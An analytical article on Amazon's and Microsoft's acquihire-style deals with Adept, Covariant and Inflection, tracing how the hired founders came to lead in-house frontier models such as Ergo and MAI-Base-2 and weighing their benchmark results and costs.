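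Amazon is short of computing power, even though Herrera puts its forecast for capital spending in 2026 at $220 billion, among the highest in the industry. Its researchers compete for chips with some of the company's largest customers, because Amazon rents computing power to other AI developers and a chip that is training an Amazon model cannot be rented out at the same time. In April 2026, Amazon promised Anthropic up to five gigawatts of computing capacity on Trainium chips, roughly the electrical output of five large nuclear reactors. Anthropic pledged to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years, and OpenAI has made commitments worth $138 billion.

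This would have affected the AGI Lab more than most groups of its size, because Amazon had kept it small to give each researcher more computing power. Amazon has not said how much the lab used. If 80 researchers used 50 chips each, and Amazon could have rented out every chip for $3 an hour, it would have earned about $105 million a year from the 4,000 chips. That is a serious expense for one research group, but it is less than 0.05% of $220 billion, so closing the lab would hardly have eased a shortage across the company.

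A chip shortage is a stronger explanation if DeSantis had a fixed amount of computing power for research, because every chip the lab used would then be one that Abbeel's group could not use, and the new model had a deadline. Even then, a shortage would explain only why Amazon stopped the lab's experiments, not why it gave up the lab as a team while advertising more than 100 jobs in the same organization.

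### Did the stake in Anthropic make the lab unnecessary?

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells Claude models through Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many developers. One could argue that Amazon didn't need its own AI research when it could profit from Anthropic's.

The dates weaken the simple version of this argument, because Amazon had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic when it released the first Nova models and founded the AGI Lab in December 2024. Fortune (2024) gave three reasons why Amazon still wanted its own models: it did not want to depend on Anthropic or any other supplier, it wanted to lower prices for its cloud customers, and those customers wanted capabilities, such as video, that Anthropic did not offer.

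A deal in April 2026 raised Amazon's commitment to Anthropic to as much as $33 billion, about four times the earlier figure, three months before the lab closed. Amazon had also become a major backer of OpenAI, and its investments in the two companies could exceed $100 billion, according to The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*. Amazon's cuts don't fit the explanation that it closed the lab because of these investments, though the timing suggests it. Amazon gave more resources to the project that most directly duplicates Anthropic's work, a large general model for programming and agents, and cut back video generation, which in 2024 had been a reason for having its own models. Of the three reasons Fortune gave for building its own models, Amazon now seems to care mainly about independence and price.

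Claude can also operate a browser, and the Stanford results suggest it may do so better than Nova Act. An AWS customer could therefore build a browser agent on Claude instead of Nova Act, and Amazon would earn money from either. As general models improved at this work, a lab that specialized in it became less valuable to Amazon. This is an inference, since Amazon has never said that Claude replaced the lab's research, but it fits the decision to keep selling Nova Act while closing the group that built it.

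### Would Amazon have kept the lab if the founders had stayed?

The lab had lost most of its original leaders by the time it closed, but Luan's resignation cannot have caused Amazon's decision to give the frontier model to Abbeel, because Luan was still running the lab at the time. Jassy had announced the new structure, which placed Amazon's AGI work under DeSantis, about two months before Luan left. The Next Web's first article wrongly put this change after the departures of Prasad and Luan, which made it look as if the lab failed because its leaders left. The new structure may have made the lab less attractive to Luan, but he has not said so.

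The earlier departures explain the closure even less well. Three of the five founders had left by about mid-2025, but the lab still put Nova Act on general sale that December. The lab was also large enough to keep operating after the other departures from the Adept team, if Amazon had wanted to keep it.

The cuts also went well beyond the lab. Shanaa and Sharma were still vice presidents when people on their teams lost their jobs, so having a leader in place did not protect a team. Amazon also wound down Nova Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas, which had no connection to Adept's founders.

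Most of the pressure on the lab, including DeSantis's narrower plan and the competition for computing power, would therefore have fallen on any small research group outside the frontier model, even one made up of longtime Amazon employees. Only the loss of the founders and the competition from Claude concern what the Adept team had brought to Amazon, and neither shows that its work was bad. Amazon still sells the product, but that is weak evidence of success, because a company may keep supporting a product to avoid annoying its customers.

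The departures probably mattered more for how the lab ended. Amazon's new model was meant for agents, and the lab had spent a year and a half training models to act as agents. Moving the whole lab into Abbeel's group would have been natural, and a founder with Luan's standing might have argued for it. Instead, Amazon invited the affected employees to look for other jobs in the company, even though this could split up the remaining Adept researchers, whom it had paid heavily to bring together in 2024.

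## Amazon and Covariant: the hired founder who now leads the frontier model

Two months after hiring the Adept team, Amazon made a similar deal with Covariant, a robotics startup in Emeryville, California. It hired about 40 people, roughly as many as seem to have come from Adept. This time the founder who mattered most to Amazon, Pieter Abbeel, stayed. He now leads Frontier Model Research (FMR), the group that released Amazon's new model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Amazon had hired him to improve its warehouse robots, but Ergo is unrelated to robotics.

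### What Covariant made

Abbeel, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, founded Covariant in 2017 with three of his former students, Peter Chen, Rocky Duan and Tianhao Zhang. They wrote software that let existing robot arms do a wider range of warehouse work, such as picking items for an order, sorting them and unloading pallets.

An ordinary industrial robot repeats a programmed movement, which works well if every part is identical and arrives in the same place. A warehouse robot may have to pick up a glass bottle, then a soft bag, then a box it has never handled. Covariant's founders wanted robots to learn how to handle such variety, so that nobody had to program each movement. According to the encyclopedia article *Covariant (company)*, they combined reinforcement learning with imitation learning, in which a model copies demonstrations. From 2018 they also collected data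 from 30 variations of robot arm in warehouses around the world, all running the same software.

In March 2024, Covariant introduced RFM-1, a model trained on text, images, videos, robot actions and sensor readings. Developers of large language models had already shown that one general model trained on varied data could replace many specialized ones, and Covariant was trying to do the same for physical work. Its customers by then included the medical supplier McKesson and the German retailer Otto Group. It had raised $222 million, and its last funding round, in April 2023, reportedly valued it at $625 million.

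### The terms of August 2024

Amazon had an obvious use for the software in its warehouses, which had more than 750,000 robots, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon hires founders of AI robotics startup Covariant* (2024). It had entered robotics more than a decade earlier by buying Kiva Systems outright, and in July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Amazon was interested in taking over Covariant too.

Amazon instead announced a hire-and-license deal on 30 August, the Friday before a holiday weekend. Abbeel, Chen and Duan joined its Fulfillment Technologies & Robotics team, along with about a quarter of Covariant's staff. LinkedIn listed more than 160 Covariant employees. Amazon also received a non-exclusive licence to Covariant's models, which it said would help its robots learn in more general ways, according to GeekWire's *Amazon hires Covariant founders, inks licensing deal with robotics AI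 startup*.

The companies did not disclose the price. In January 2025, The Washington Post reported that a whistleblower had put it at $380 million in a complaint to US regulators, plus a final $20 million licence payment one year after the deal closed. If that is right, Amazon paid about $10 million for each person it hired, close to the rough estimate of $11 million for Adept. Both figures may exclude the new employees' pay.

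The whistleblower also said that Amazon had structured the deal to avoid merger review. Fabbri explains in *Whistleblower Alleges Amazon's AI Licensing Deal Violated Antitrust Laws* that the reported price was more than three times the $119.5 million threshold for notifying the authorities. Amazon defended the structure as legal.

The whistleblower also alleged that the contract restricted Covariant's future sales and licences, and that Covariant would owe Amazon money if it broke the limits. Amazon called its licence non-exclusive, but a large enough penalty would make many sales pointless even though Covariant still owned the technology. The amounts are not public, so it is hard to tell whether the licence was non-exclusive in practice.

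It is also unclear who received the money. *Covariant (company)* reports that the founders got substantial payouts while investors and ordinary employees got very little. This is surprising because $380 million is more than the $222 million investors had put in. If Covariant had distributed all of it and the investors had the usual right to be paid first, they would have recovered their money, leaving $158 million for everyone else. So either much of the $380 million went to the founders and other hires rather than to the shareholders, or "very little" means little compared with the $625 million valuation.

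### The remaining company and the other founders

Ted Stinson, Covariant's chief operating officer, became its chief executive, and Zhang, the only founder who did not go to Amazon, stayed to run the company with him. Covariant presented the deal as a way to improve its business position (Michel, 2024, *Amazon hires three of the founders of AI robotics company Covariant*). At the end of 2024, Covariant was still serving warehouses and other customers, according to *Tech giants forge strategic partnerships to secure talent and technology without acquisitions*.

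The whistleblower, by contrast, described Covariant as a "zombie" that existed only on paper to collect the last $20 million, which would have come due around the end of August 2025. Covariant's public silence makes this more believable. By March 2026, it had posted nothing new on its website, LinkedIn, X or YouTube since the deal. It could still be maintaining software in existing warehouses, but a company looking for new customers would be unlikely to stay silent for a year and a half. It is unclear whether Covariant still has a working business.

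Little is known about the people who left for Amazon, apart from Abbeel. Chen and Duan started in the robotics team, but it is unclear whether they still work there, or how many of the other hires do. The stated reason for the deal was to improve Amazon's robots, but there is no public evidence of how much Covariant's models have improved them.

### How Abbeel moved from robots to language models

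Abbeel began working outside robotics within four months, when he and David Luan of Adept announced the AGI Lab. *Tech giants forge strategic partnerships* reports that Amazon had "paired" the two men to run the lab, but it also gives the wrong month for the Covariant deal. Amazon named only Luan as the lab's head. It described Abbeel as "Amazon Scholar, Robotics"; Scholar is its title for academics who work with the company while keeping their university posts.

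A year later, Andy Jassy put Abbeel in charge of frontier model research as part of the reorganization under Peter DeSantis. Abbeel was by then a Distinguished Scientist, though still in robotics. Goldman reports that Jassy justified the choice by citing Abbeel's "deep expertise in generative AI and reinforcement learning" and Covariant's work on the first commercial foundation model for robots.

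Abbeel's experience in robotics is relevant to training frontier models. A robot arm can learn to pick up objects by trial and error, with a reward for each success, and a coding model can learn to fix programs in the same way, with a reward when a program passes its tests. The data are completely different, but in both cases researchers have to design useful rewards, run huge numbers of attempts and stop the model from finding a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the job. Abbeel had worked on such problems for years, and at OpenAI and Covariant he had also worked with people who were building large models.

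Amazon could not have planned in August 2024 for Abbeel to lead its frontier model. Rohit Prasad was leading its AGI organization at the time, and the company had not yet released its first Nova models. The job opened up for Abbeel only because Prasad left and Amazon changed its strategy. That change also helped to end the AGI Lab, and so hurt the other team Amazon had hired in 2024.

### What Ergo is

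According to *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026), Ergo is FMR's first model. Amazon released it less than a year after Abbeel took over. Ergo is open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Amazon's free licence lets companies modify Ergo and build it into products they sell, if they follow an acceptable use policy.

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, but it uses only 55 billion of them, or 5 percent, for each token, which is a word or part of a word. According to TrustList's *Ergo*, the model is a "mixture of experts", which means it has many small networks side by side. It selects 8 of 256 such networks for each token, while one more network and some other parts work on every token. Each token therefore takes much less computation than in an ordinary model of the same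 size.

All 256 networks must stay in memory because the model may use any of them for the next token. The smallest version of Ergo is 626 gigabytes, so running it requires a server with several high-end AI chips. Amazon also optimized Ergo for its own chips, and TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), said it was unclear how easy the model would initially be to run elsewhere.

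Most customers will probably rent Ergo through Amazon's cloud, where it costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens (Gillin, 2026, *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*). Repeated input costs only 3 cents per million tokens, which matters a lot for agents because they send the record of their earlier work back to the model at every step.

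A job in which an agent sends 2 million tokens, 1.8 million of them repeats, and writes 50,000 tokens would cost about 40 cents with the discount and $2.15 without it. Ergo writes more than 400 tokens per second on Amazon's Trainium3 chips, so the writing would take about two minutes. A "Turbo" mode that adds a second type of chip reaches 2,200 tokens per second and would take 23 seconds. But Turbo is still a limited preview, and Amazon has not announced its price (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*).

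### How good is Ergo?

Amazon compared Ergo with other companies' models on 12 tests. Three of the tests are Amazon's own, with tasks from its businesses, including retail and chip design. Amazon says it did not train Ergo on the data for these tasks, so the model could not have memorized the answers. The main rivals in the table are Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On the tests of software and terminal work, the score is the percentage of tasks a model solves on its first attempt.

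| Test and what it measures | Who ran it | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE: software engineering at Amazon | Amazon | 65.4 | 58.6 | 80.8 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon: very long tasks at Amazon | Amazon | 20.5 | 13.1 | 44.9 | 60.1 |
| DeepSWE: software engineering, public test | Amazon | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0: work in a text-based command window | Amazon; an independent leaderboard for Claude | 46.2 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 65.2 |
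| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1: similar work on scientific problems | Amazon | 21.3 | 35.7 | 67.9 | 61.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA: professional work | Independent leaderboard | 70.0 | 73.3 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

Ergo beat Kimi on all three of Amazon's own tests but lost to it on eight of the nine public ones. Amazon argues that its own tests are the most objective because their data stayed out of training. That is an advantage over public tests, whose tasks and solutions can end up in a model's training data. Amazon also reported that Ergo was 13 to 40 points behind the two closed models on its own tests, so it didn't simply choose tests that its model would win.

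But a company's model can still have an advantage on internal tests when the tasks are kept out of its training data. Researchers who check a test repeatedly during development tend to keep the versions of a model that do well on it. They may also choose training material that resembles their own company's code. It is unclear whether either happened here, but outsiders cannot easily check results on internal tests. For a customer whose work looks nothing like Amazon's, the public tests may be a better guide, and Kimi scores higher on them.

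Amazon also says that Ergo ranks first among US open-weight models on all seven coding tests it reported. That ranking excludes Kimi, a Chinese model that scored higher on three of the seven. Outside coding, Ergo's results are mixed. Of two tests of professional work, it did well on AutomationBench-AA, where the scores come from an independent leaderboard, but came sixth of eight open-weight models on GDPval-AA, which Amazon ran itself.

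DeSantis said at Amazon's re:Invent conference that Ergo was "not quite as good" as the latest closed models, but close. That is fair for DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA but much too generous for the longest tasks, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost three times as high. The results better support his claim that Ergo was ahead of the best models from a few months before. It beat both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from the previous generation, on 11 of the 12 tests.

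Speed and price may be better reasons to choose Ergo. On AI SWE, Ergo took 14.3 minutes and cost $1.41 per task on average, while Kimi took 21.7 minutes and cost $1.58. Ergo also solved more of the tasks. Including failed attempts, each solved task cost about $2.16 with Ergo and $2.70 with Kimi, making Ergo 20 percent cheaper. These figures also come from Amazon's tests.

Analysts were not especially impressed by the model itself. Herrera reports that Mike Gualtieri of Forrester thought it kept Amazon competitive without putting it ahead of anyone. Gualtieri also pointed out that Amazon often makes its own version of something it already sells for other companies, and that Ergo gives customers an open-weight model that is not Chinese. Some companies will care more about a model's not being Chinese than about a few points on a test. DeSantis had admitted in June that Amazon was behind, so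 a model that competes with the best open-weight ones is clear progress.

### How much of Ergo comes from the Covariant deal?

The deal brought Amazon a licence, a team and Abbeel, and the licence probably contributed least to Ergo. Covariant's models worked with images, robot movements and sensor readings, while Ergo takes in and produces only text. Amazon's researchers may have used lessons from Covariant's training methods, but they can hardly have used much of the robot models themselves.

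The Covariant team's contribution to Ergo is unknown. Amazon published its announcement under the group's name, and apart from Abbeel, neither the company nor the press appears to have identified any former Covariant or Adept employee who worked on the model. Bryan Silverthorn and Kelsey Szot, who came from Adept and were still at Amazon in February 2026, could have contributed. But Adept specialized in software that works from the screen, and Ergo cannot read screenshots, so it could not simply replace the model in Nova Act.

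Abbeel led the group for almost the whole year before the release, and Amazon kept his work going when it closed the AGI Lab, as GeekWire reported. He very likely made some difference, because the head of such a group normally has a large say in whom it hires, which experiments get computing power and when a model is ready.

Amazon also gave Abbeel advantages that Covariant could not have, including its own chips, a huge budget and researchers who had already built two generations of Nova models. DeSantis also shifted resources to FMR from other groups. It is unclear how much of Ergo builds on work that Amazon had started before Abbeel took over.

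If, hypothetically, Amazon spent $1 billion a year on this research, and Abbeel made that money 10 percent more productive than the next-best candidate would have, his leadership would be worth $100 million a year. Amazon would recoup the reported $400 million in four years, or in one year if its budget were $4 billion. The real budget is not public and nobody can measure the 10 percent, but a good leader is worth more to a company that spends more. This may be why Amazon could afford to pay so much for a small team without knowing exactly what its members would do.

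Ergo is therefore better evidence for Abbeel's value to Amazon than for the value of the whole Covariant deal. Amazon hired about 40 people and licensed a set of robot models, and only one of the 40 has a known connection to Ergo. The deal may also have helped in Amazon's warehouses, as intended, but Amazon has not published results that would show this.

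## Microsoft and Inflection: from running Copilot to building models

Like Pieter Abbeel at Amazon, Mustafa Suleyman started in one job and ended up building frontier models. Microsoft hired him from Inflection in March 2024 to run the consumer version of Copilot, its AI assistant. Two years later, when Copilot had a small share of the chatbot market, Microsoft gave it to another executive and left Suleyman to focus on building models. Microsoft's own models started well behind the leaders but have since come much closer.

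### The terms of March 2024

Suleyman had founded Inflection in 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. Simonyan went with him to Microsoft, but Hoffman did not. About 70 employees also moved, according to VentureBeat. The encyclopedia article *Inflection AI* lists 70 employees for the whole company, so Microsoft hired nearly everyone, while Amazon hired only about a quarter of Covariant's staff.

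Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million. A company profile, also titled *Inflection AI*, divides this into $620 million for the licence and $30 million for a promise not to compete. The stated purpose of the $30 million is doubtful because Fridman's account of the contracts describes a promise not to sue, and Inflection went on to sell AI software to businesses, as Microsoft does.

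Formally, Microsoft paid almost entirely for technology. But $650 million for 70 people is about $9.3 million each, close to the rough figures of $10 million for Covariant and $11 million for Adept. The three startups had very different technology: a chatbot, robot software and office agents. If the licences had set the prices, such similar prices per person would be quite a coincidence.

The same profile says that Inflection's investors got back between 1.1 and 1.5 times their money. Microsoft's payment alone could not have covered that, because Inflection had raised $1.525 billion, and 1.1 times that is almost $1.7 billion, more than two and a half times the payment. Inflection may have added cash it had not yet spent, though VentureBeat reports that it had used "a good chunk" of its funding. The multiples may also include shares that the investors kept, or apply to only some investors.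 One of these explanations would also have to be true for the payment to make investors whole, as Microsoft said it would.

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and depended on OpenAI's models for its most important new products, so it had reason to want a second source of AI expertise. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, presents the deal as part of an effort to diversify that also included an agreement with the French developer Mistral and more research inside Microsoft. Buying Inflection outright would have been risky, because the FTC had opened an inquiry into the OpenAI partnership two months earlier. Authorities in Britain, Europe and the United States examined the hire-and-license deal anyway, but Microsoft kept the team.

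### Two years in charge of Copilot

Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and reported to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Simonyan became the division's chief scientist. Fortune (2024) reported that this put Microsoft's consumer AI work under one leader for the first time. Suleyman's projects included building Copilot into Windows and adding conversational features to the Bing search engine.

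Microsoft lost at least one senior executive over Suleyman's appointment. Mikhail Parakhin had been running Bing, the Edge browser and the consumer version of Copilot, and Nadella moved his group under Suleyman. Neowin reported that Parakhin was unhappy with the arrangement and left soon afterwards. He later became chief technology officer of Shopify, an e-commerce company. Hiring a startup's team can therefore lead the buyer to lose existing staff, a loss not included in the reported cost of the deal.

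Microsoft uses the name Copilot for many products, which makes Suleyman's results hard to judge. GeekWire reported in March 2026 that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid assistant for business users of programs such as Word and Excel, had 15 million paying users, about 3 percent of the users of those programs. It also cited estimates by the web analytics company Statcounter that Copilot had a low single-digit share of chatbot use worldwide, far behind ChatGPT.

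The first figure is weak evidence of Suleyman's performance, because other executives ran the business version. The second is more relevant, and it is poor for a product that Microsoft could put in front of every Windows user. Microsoft could not blame the underlying models, since Copilot ran on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

Copilot trailed ChatGPT partly for reasons outside Suleyman's control. ChatGPT had been on the market for 16 months when he arrived, and many people were already in the habit of using it. Microsoft had also confused its customers by offering more than a dozen versions of Copilot at one point, according to *Microsoft's Satya Nadella bet big on OpenAI and Copilot* (Oreskovic, 2026). Suleyman was responsible for only some of them. Copilot's share when he took over is unclear, so the estimate shows that he did not catch up with ChatGPT but not whether Copilot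 gained or lost share under him.

Suleyman had no record of mass-market success when Microsoft hired him. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had about six million monthly users at its peak, and *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* concluded at the time that the startup had "struggled to gain traction" despite its talent and money. Suleyman's team knew how to train a large model and give a chatbot a pleasant manner, but at Inflection they had not figured out how to get hundreds of millions of people to switch assistants.

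### The contract with OpenAI

For most of Suleyman's first two years, Microsoft was not free to compete fully with OpenAI in building the most advanced models. After the two companies renegotiated their contract in the autumn of 2025, Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft was "free to pursue our own superintelligence" while still working closely with OpenAI. A year later he told employees that Microsoft had been "set free", according to *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026).

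The old contract's exact limit on model size is unclear, but it did not forbid large models altogether. In August 2025, before the new agreement, Microsoft released MAI-1-preview, trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The model ranked 13th for text on LMArena, behind models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, according to Dataconomy (2025). Microsoft planned to use it for some of Copilot's text features.

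Because of the contract, it is unfair to blame the Inflection team for not building a frontier model before late 2025. The contract also gave Microsoft little reason to spend heavily on a model that could not replace OpenAI's. It is a much weaker excuse for Copilot's results, because the known terms did not stop Microsoft from making a popular assistant, and the partnership supplied the best part of the product. The first 19 months or so are therefore a fair test of Suleyman as the head of a consumer business, but not of his team as model builders.

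In November 2025, shortly after the renegotiation, Microsoft formed a Superintelligence team under Suleyman. Simonyan and other leading researchers from Microsoft AI shifted their focus to it, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). Suleyman used "humanist" to mean AI that people keep within limits and aim at particular problems. He conceded that Microsoft would need several years to be fully on the path to the frontier.

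### Demotion or promotion?

On 17 March 2026, Nadella merged the consumer and business versions of Copilot into one organization and put Jacob Andreou in charge of the product. Andreou had spent eight years at Snap before joining Microsoft in 2025. He had already been leading the consumer product under Suleyman, but now he reported to Nadella and only informally to Suleyman. Three other executives took charge of the Microsoft 365 programs and the software underneath Copilot.

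Suleyman kept his title and still reported to Nadella. He also joined a five-person committee to coordinate Copilot, but his main job was now the Superintelligence team.

One can read this as a demotion. GeekWire wrote that Microsoft was "narrowing the role" of its AI chief, and formally it did. Suleyman lost Copilot, the product he had come to run, and one of his own subordinates took it over. Copilot trailed ChatGPT and had a low single-digit share of the market, which gave Nadella an obvious reason to try someone else.

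Nadella and Suleyman gave a more flattering account in their memos to staff. Nadella wrote that progress on models was "more critical than ever to our success as a company". Suleyman wrote that he had been working for some time on a plan to unify Copilot, and that building superintelligence had been his mission at Microsoft from the start. Neither memo mentioned Copilot's market share. Executives rarely announce that a colleague has failed, so the tone of the memos is weak evidence.

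The dates and the money better support the view that Microsoft was giving model building a higher priority. Microsoft had created the Superintelligence team four months before the March reorganization, so it did not create the job to soften a demotion for Suleyman. He wrote that the team's long-term supply of computing power was already settled, and by August the team was training a model on 16,000 Nvidia chips. Oreskovic also took the move as a sign that Microsoft was getting more serious about its own models.

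Suleyman probably lost Copilot because of weak adoption, but the new OpenAI contract meant Microsoft had something else important for him to do. Without that contract, he might well have left in the same reorganization.

Both memos also cited lower costs for running AI products as a practical reason for the work on models. Microsoft keeps more of the revenue when its own model answers a Copilot user's question, because it doesn't have to share it with a partner. Ehsan quotes Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, who in July 2026 called the use of more varied models "a margin improvement opportunity."

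### From MAI-1-preview to MAI-Base-2

Microsoft released seven models of its own in June 2026. The most important was MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It can take in about 600 pages of text at once. Microsoft AI (2026) made a modest claim for its own product in its October catalogue, describing the model's reasoning as "competitive".

According to the technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft AI, 2026), the researchers used no text generated by language models in the first stage of training and tried to remove such text from the data they collected. This matters for judging the team because a developer can get close to a stronger model fairly cheaply by training on its output, and Microsoft had easy access to OpenAI's models. The team appears not to have taken this shortcut with the base model.

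Microsoft also adapted MAI-Thinking-1 to its own AI chip, the Maia 200. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) reports that running the company's models on the chip brought a 1.4-fold gain in performance per watt, on top of an earlier improvement. Amazon gave the same reason for putting its model and chip teams under Peter DeSantis.

On 15 October 2026, Microsoft announced that it had finished the first stage of training a much larger model, MAI-Base-2. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them, or about 3 percent, for each token. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion and uses 5 percent. Ehsan reports that the training took 38 days in August and September on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips.

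Running 16,000 chips for 38 days takes about 14.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $5 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $73 million, a ninth of what Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection. This estimate leaves out salaries, data and the smaller experiments that come before such a run. Even so, it suggests why a company might pay more for people who know how to train a model than for the training itself.

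### What the comparison with GPT-5.6 covers

Suleyman went further at a staff meeting on the day of the announcement, saying that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the computing power. Business Insider reported the remarks, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026).

If he was right and both companies paid the assumed $5 per hour for equivalent chips, OpenAI's run would have cost $292 million and Microsoft's $219 million less. Three such savings would more than cover the $650 million. But Microsoft trained its model later, and methods improve quickly, so some of the difference may be due to timing rather than the team.

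The comparison was between base models, not products that people can use. Microsoft had privately tested how well each model predicted patterns in information, using its technical knowledge of OpenAI's models. In its public announcement, Microsoft did not mention OpenAI. It compared MAI-Base-2 with an open-weight base model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and said its own training had been 4 to 12 times as efficient. Suleyman gave his staff only the higher figure.

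More precise numbers came out in November. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI developers should all publish a measure called perplexity, and use it to agree on safety standards (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A base model reads a text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. To test it, researchers take a text that was not in the training data and record the probability, *p*, that the model gave to each token that actually followed. For a text of *N* tokens, the log-perplexity is

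L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of L means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−L), which is about 44 percent for a score of 0.819.

Suleyman replied the same day with Microsoft's scores on OpenAI's test data. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) lists them beside OpenAI's scores. The last column of the table converts the scores with the formula.

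| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft, previous base model | 0.878 | 42% |
| Microsoft, MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI, a recent model that has produced mathematical breakthroughs | about 0.76 | 47% |

These small differences add up because a model makes such a prediction for every token it writes. By this measure, Microsoft's previous base model had closed about a fifth of the gap between GPT-4 and OpenAI's best score in the table, and MAI-Base-2 had closed about three fifths. That is fast progress for a team that had been free to aim for the frontier for only a year.

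Suleyman described the result more carefully in public than in his speech to employees. He wrote that MAI-Base-2 was "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, and didn't say it was better. The two statements may rest on different test data, so both could be correct. But a clear win on OpenAI's own test would have been good publicity, so he would probably have mentioned it. The safest conclusion is that the two base models are about equal and that OpenAI has since built better ones.

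Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity scores are hard to compare between models with different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Microsoft and OpenAI use the same one, so their scores can be compared. His other objection still applies: perplexity leaves out everything that happens after the first stage of training, which he considers at least half the picture. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with similar perplexity, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Nearly all of the improvement came from later training, especially in reasoning. Microsoft could therefore match OpenAI's base model and still end up with a much worse product, or a better one.

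### How the finished models compare

MAI-Base-2 was still in its later stages of training in October, and Microsoft does not appear to have released a general-purpose model built on it since. The seven models it released on 17 November 2026 were mostly for particular jobs. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) compares several of them with rivals:

- **MAI Code 2**, for programming, reached 98 percent of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 percent of the price, and 96 percent of the quality of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 5 percent of the price.
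- **MAI Code 2 Flash**, a smaller version, matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at 65 percent of the price.
- **MAI Cyber 2 Flash**, for computer security, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one test at less than 2 percent of the cost per task.

These are impressive results for a company that 15 months earlier had ranked 13th. But the comparisons for MAI Code 2 make it look somewhat better than it is. TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026) notes that Microsoft calculated the cost with a 50 percent promotional discount. At full price, if rivals' prices stayed the same, the model would cost about 80 percent as much as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 10 percent as much as Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

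The quality figures are averages over four programming tests, and an average can hide a bad result. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports as its main finding a "cliff" on one of the four, SWE-Atlas. A hypothetical model that reached 105 percent of its rival's score on three tests and 77 percent on the fourth would average 98 percent, but it would disappoint a customer whose work resembled the fourth test.

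Microsoft says that the new programming models are for everyday business software and that it has not yet tuned them for scientific research or very long tasks. The best closed models have a large lead over Ergo on such tasks, and Microsoft has given no figures showing that its own models do better. OpenAI had also moved on to GPT-6.2 by the end of November.

Microsoft's finished models are near the top in some practical areas, often at a much lower price, but they do not lead in every area. Suleyman's talk of superintelligence would suggest stronger results. These models may still be what Microsoft needs, because it can use its own cheap models for ordinary work and OpenAI's for the hardest questions.

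### Simonyan and the rest of the team

Simonyan has worked alongside Suleyman throughout, as chief scientist of Microsoft AI from March 2024 and of the Superintelligence team from November 2025. Business Chief's *Inside CEO Mustafa Suleyman’s Vision for Microsoft AI* also names him in the latter position, and there is no sign that he has left. If he is still there, both of the founders Microsoft hired have stayed for more than two and a half years, whereas Amazon lost four of the five Adept founders in less than two.

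Microsoft has not published how many of the roughly 70 other employees who came from Inflection remain, or which of them worked on the MAI models. One guess is that they had a better reason to stay than the Adept team did, because two of Inflection's founders are still in senior posts.

It is also hard to say how much the Inflection team contributed to the models' progress. Business Chief reports that the Superintelligence team includes researchers from Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Under its contract, Microsoft had early access to OpenAI's best models and intellectual property, so the team could study a leading competitor's technology, which most laboratories cannot do. The team also had the backing of Microsoft, which spent $116 billion on capital projects in its 2026 financial year. The $650 million Inflection deal cost about half a percent of that.

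Suleyman and Simonyan set the direction of the work, and the results have been good since the contract changed. Microsoft's AI business had revenue of more than $37 billion a year by early 2026. If better in-house models raised its profit margin by one percentage point, they would add $370 million a year, enough to recover the reported payment to Inflection in less than two years. The real effect on the margin is not public, and the calculation ignores the large sums Microsoft has spent on training since.

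Microsoft got little visible benefit from hiring Suleyman to run Copilot, and considerably more from later having him build models. His team had the right skills for building models from the start, but Microsoft could make full use of them only after it changed a contract with another company.

### Inflection after the deal

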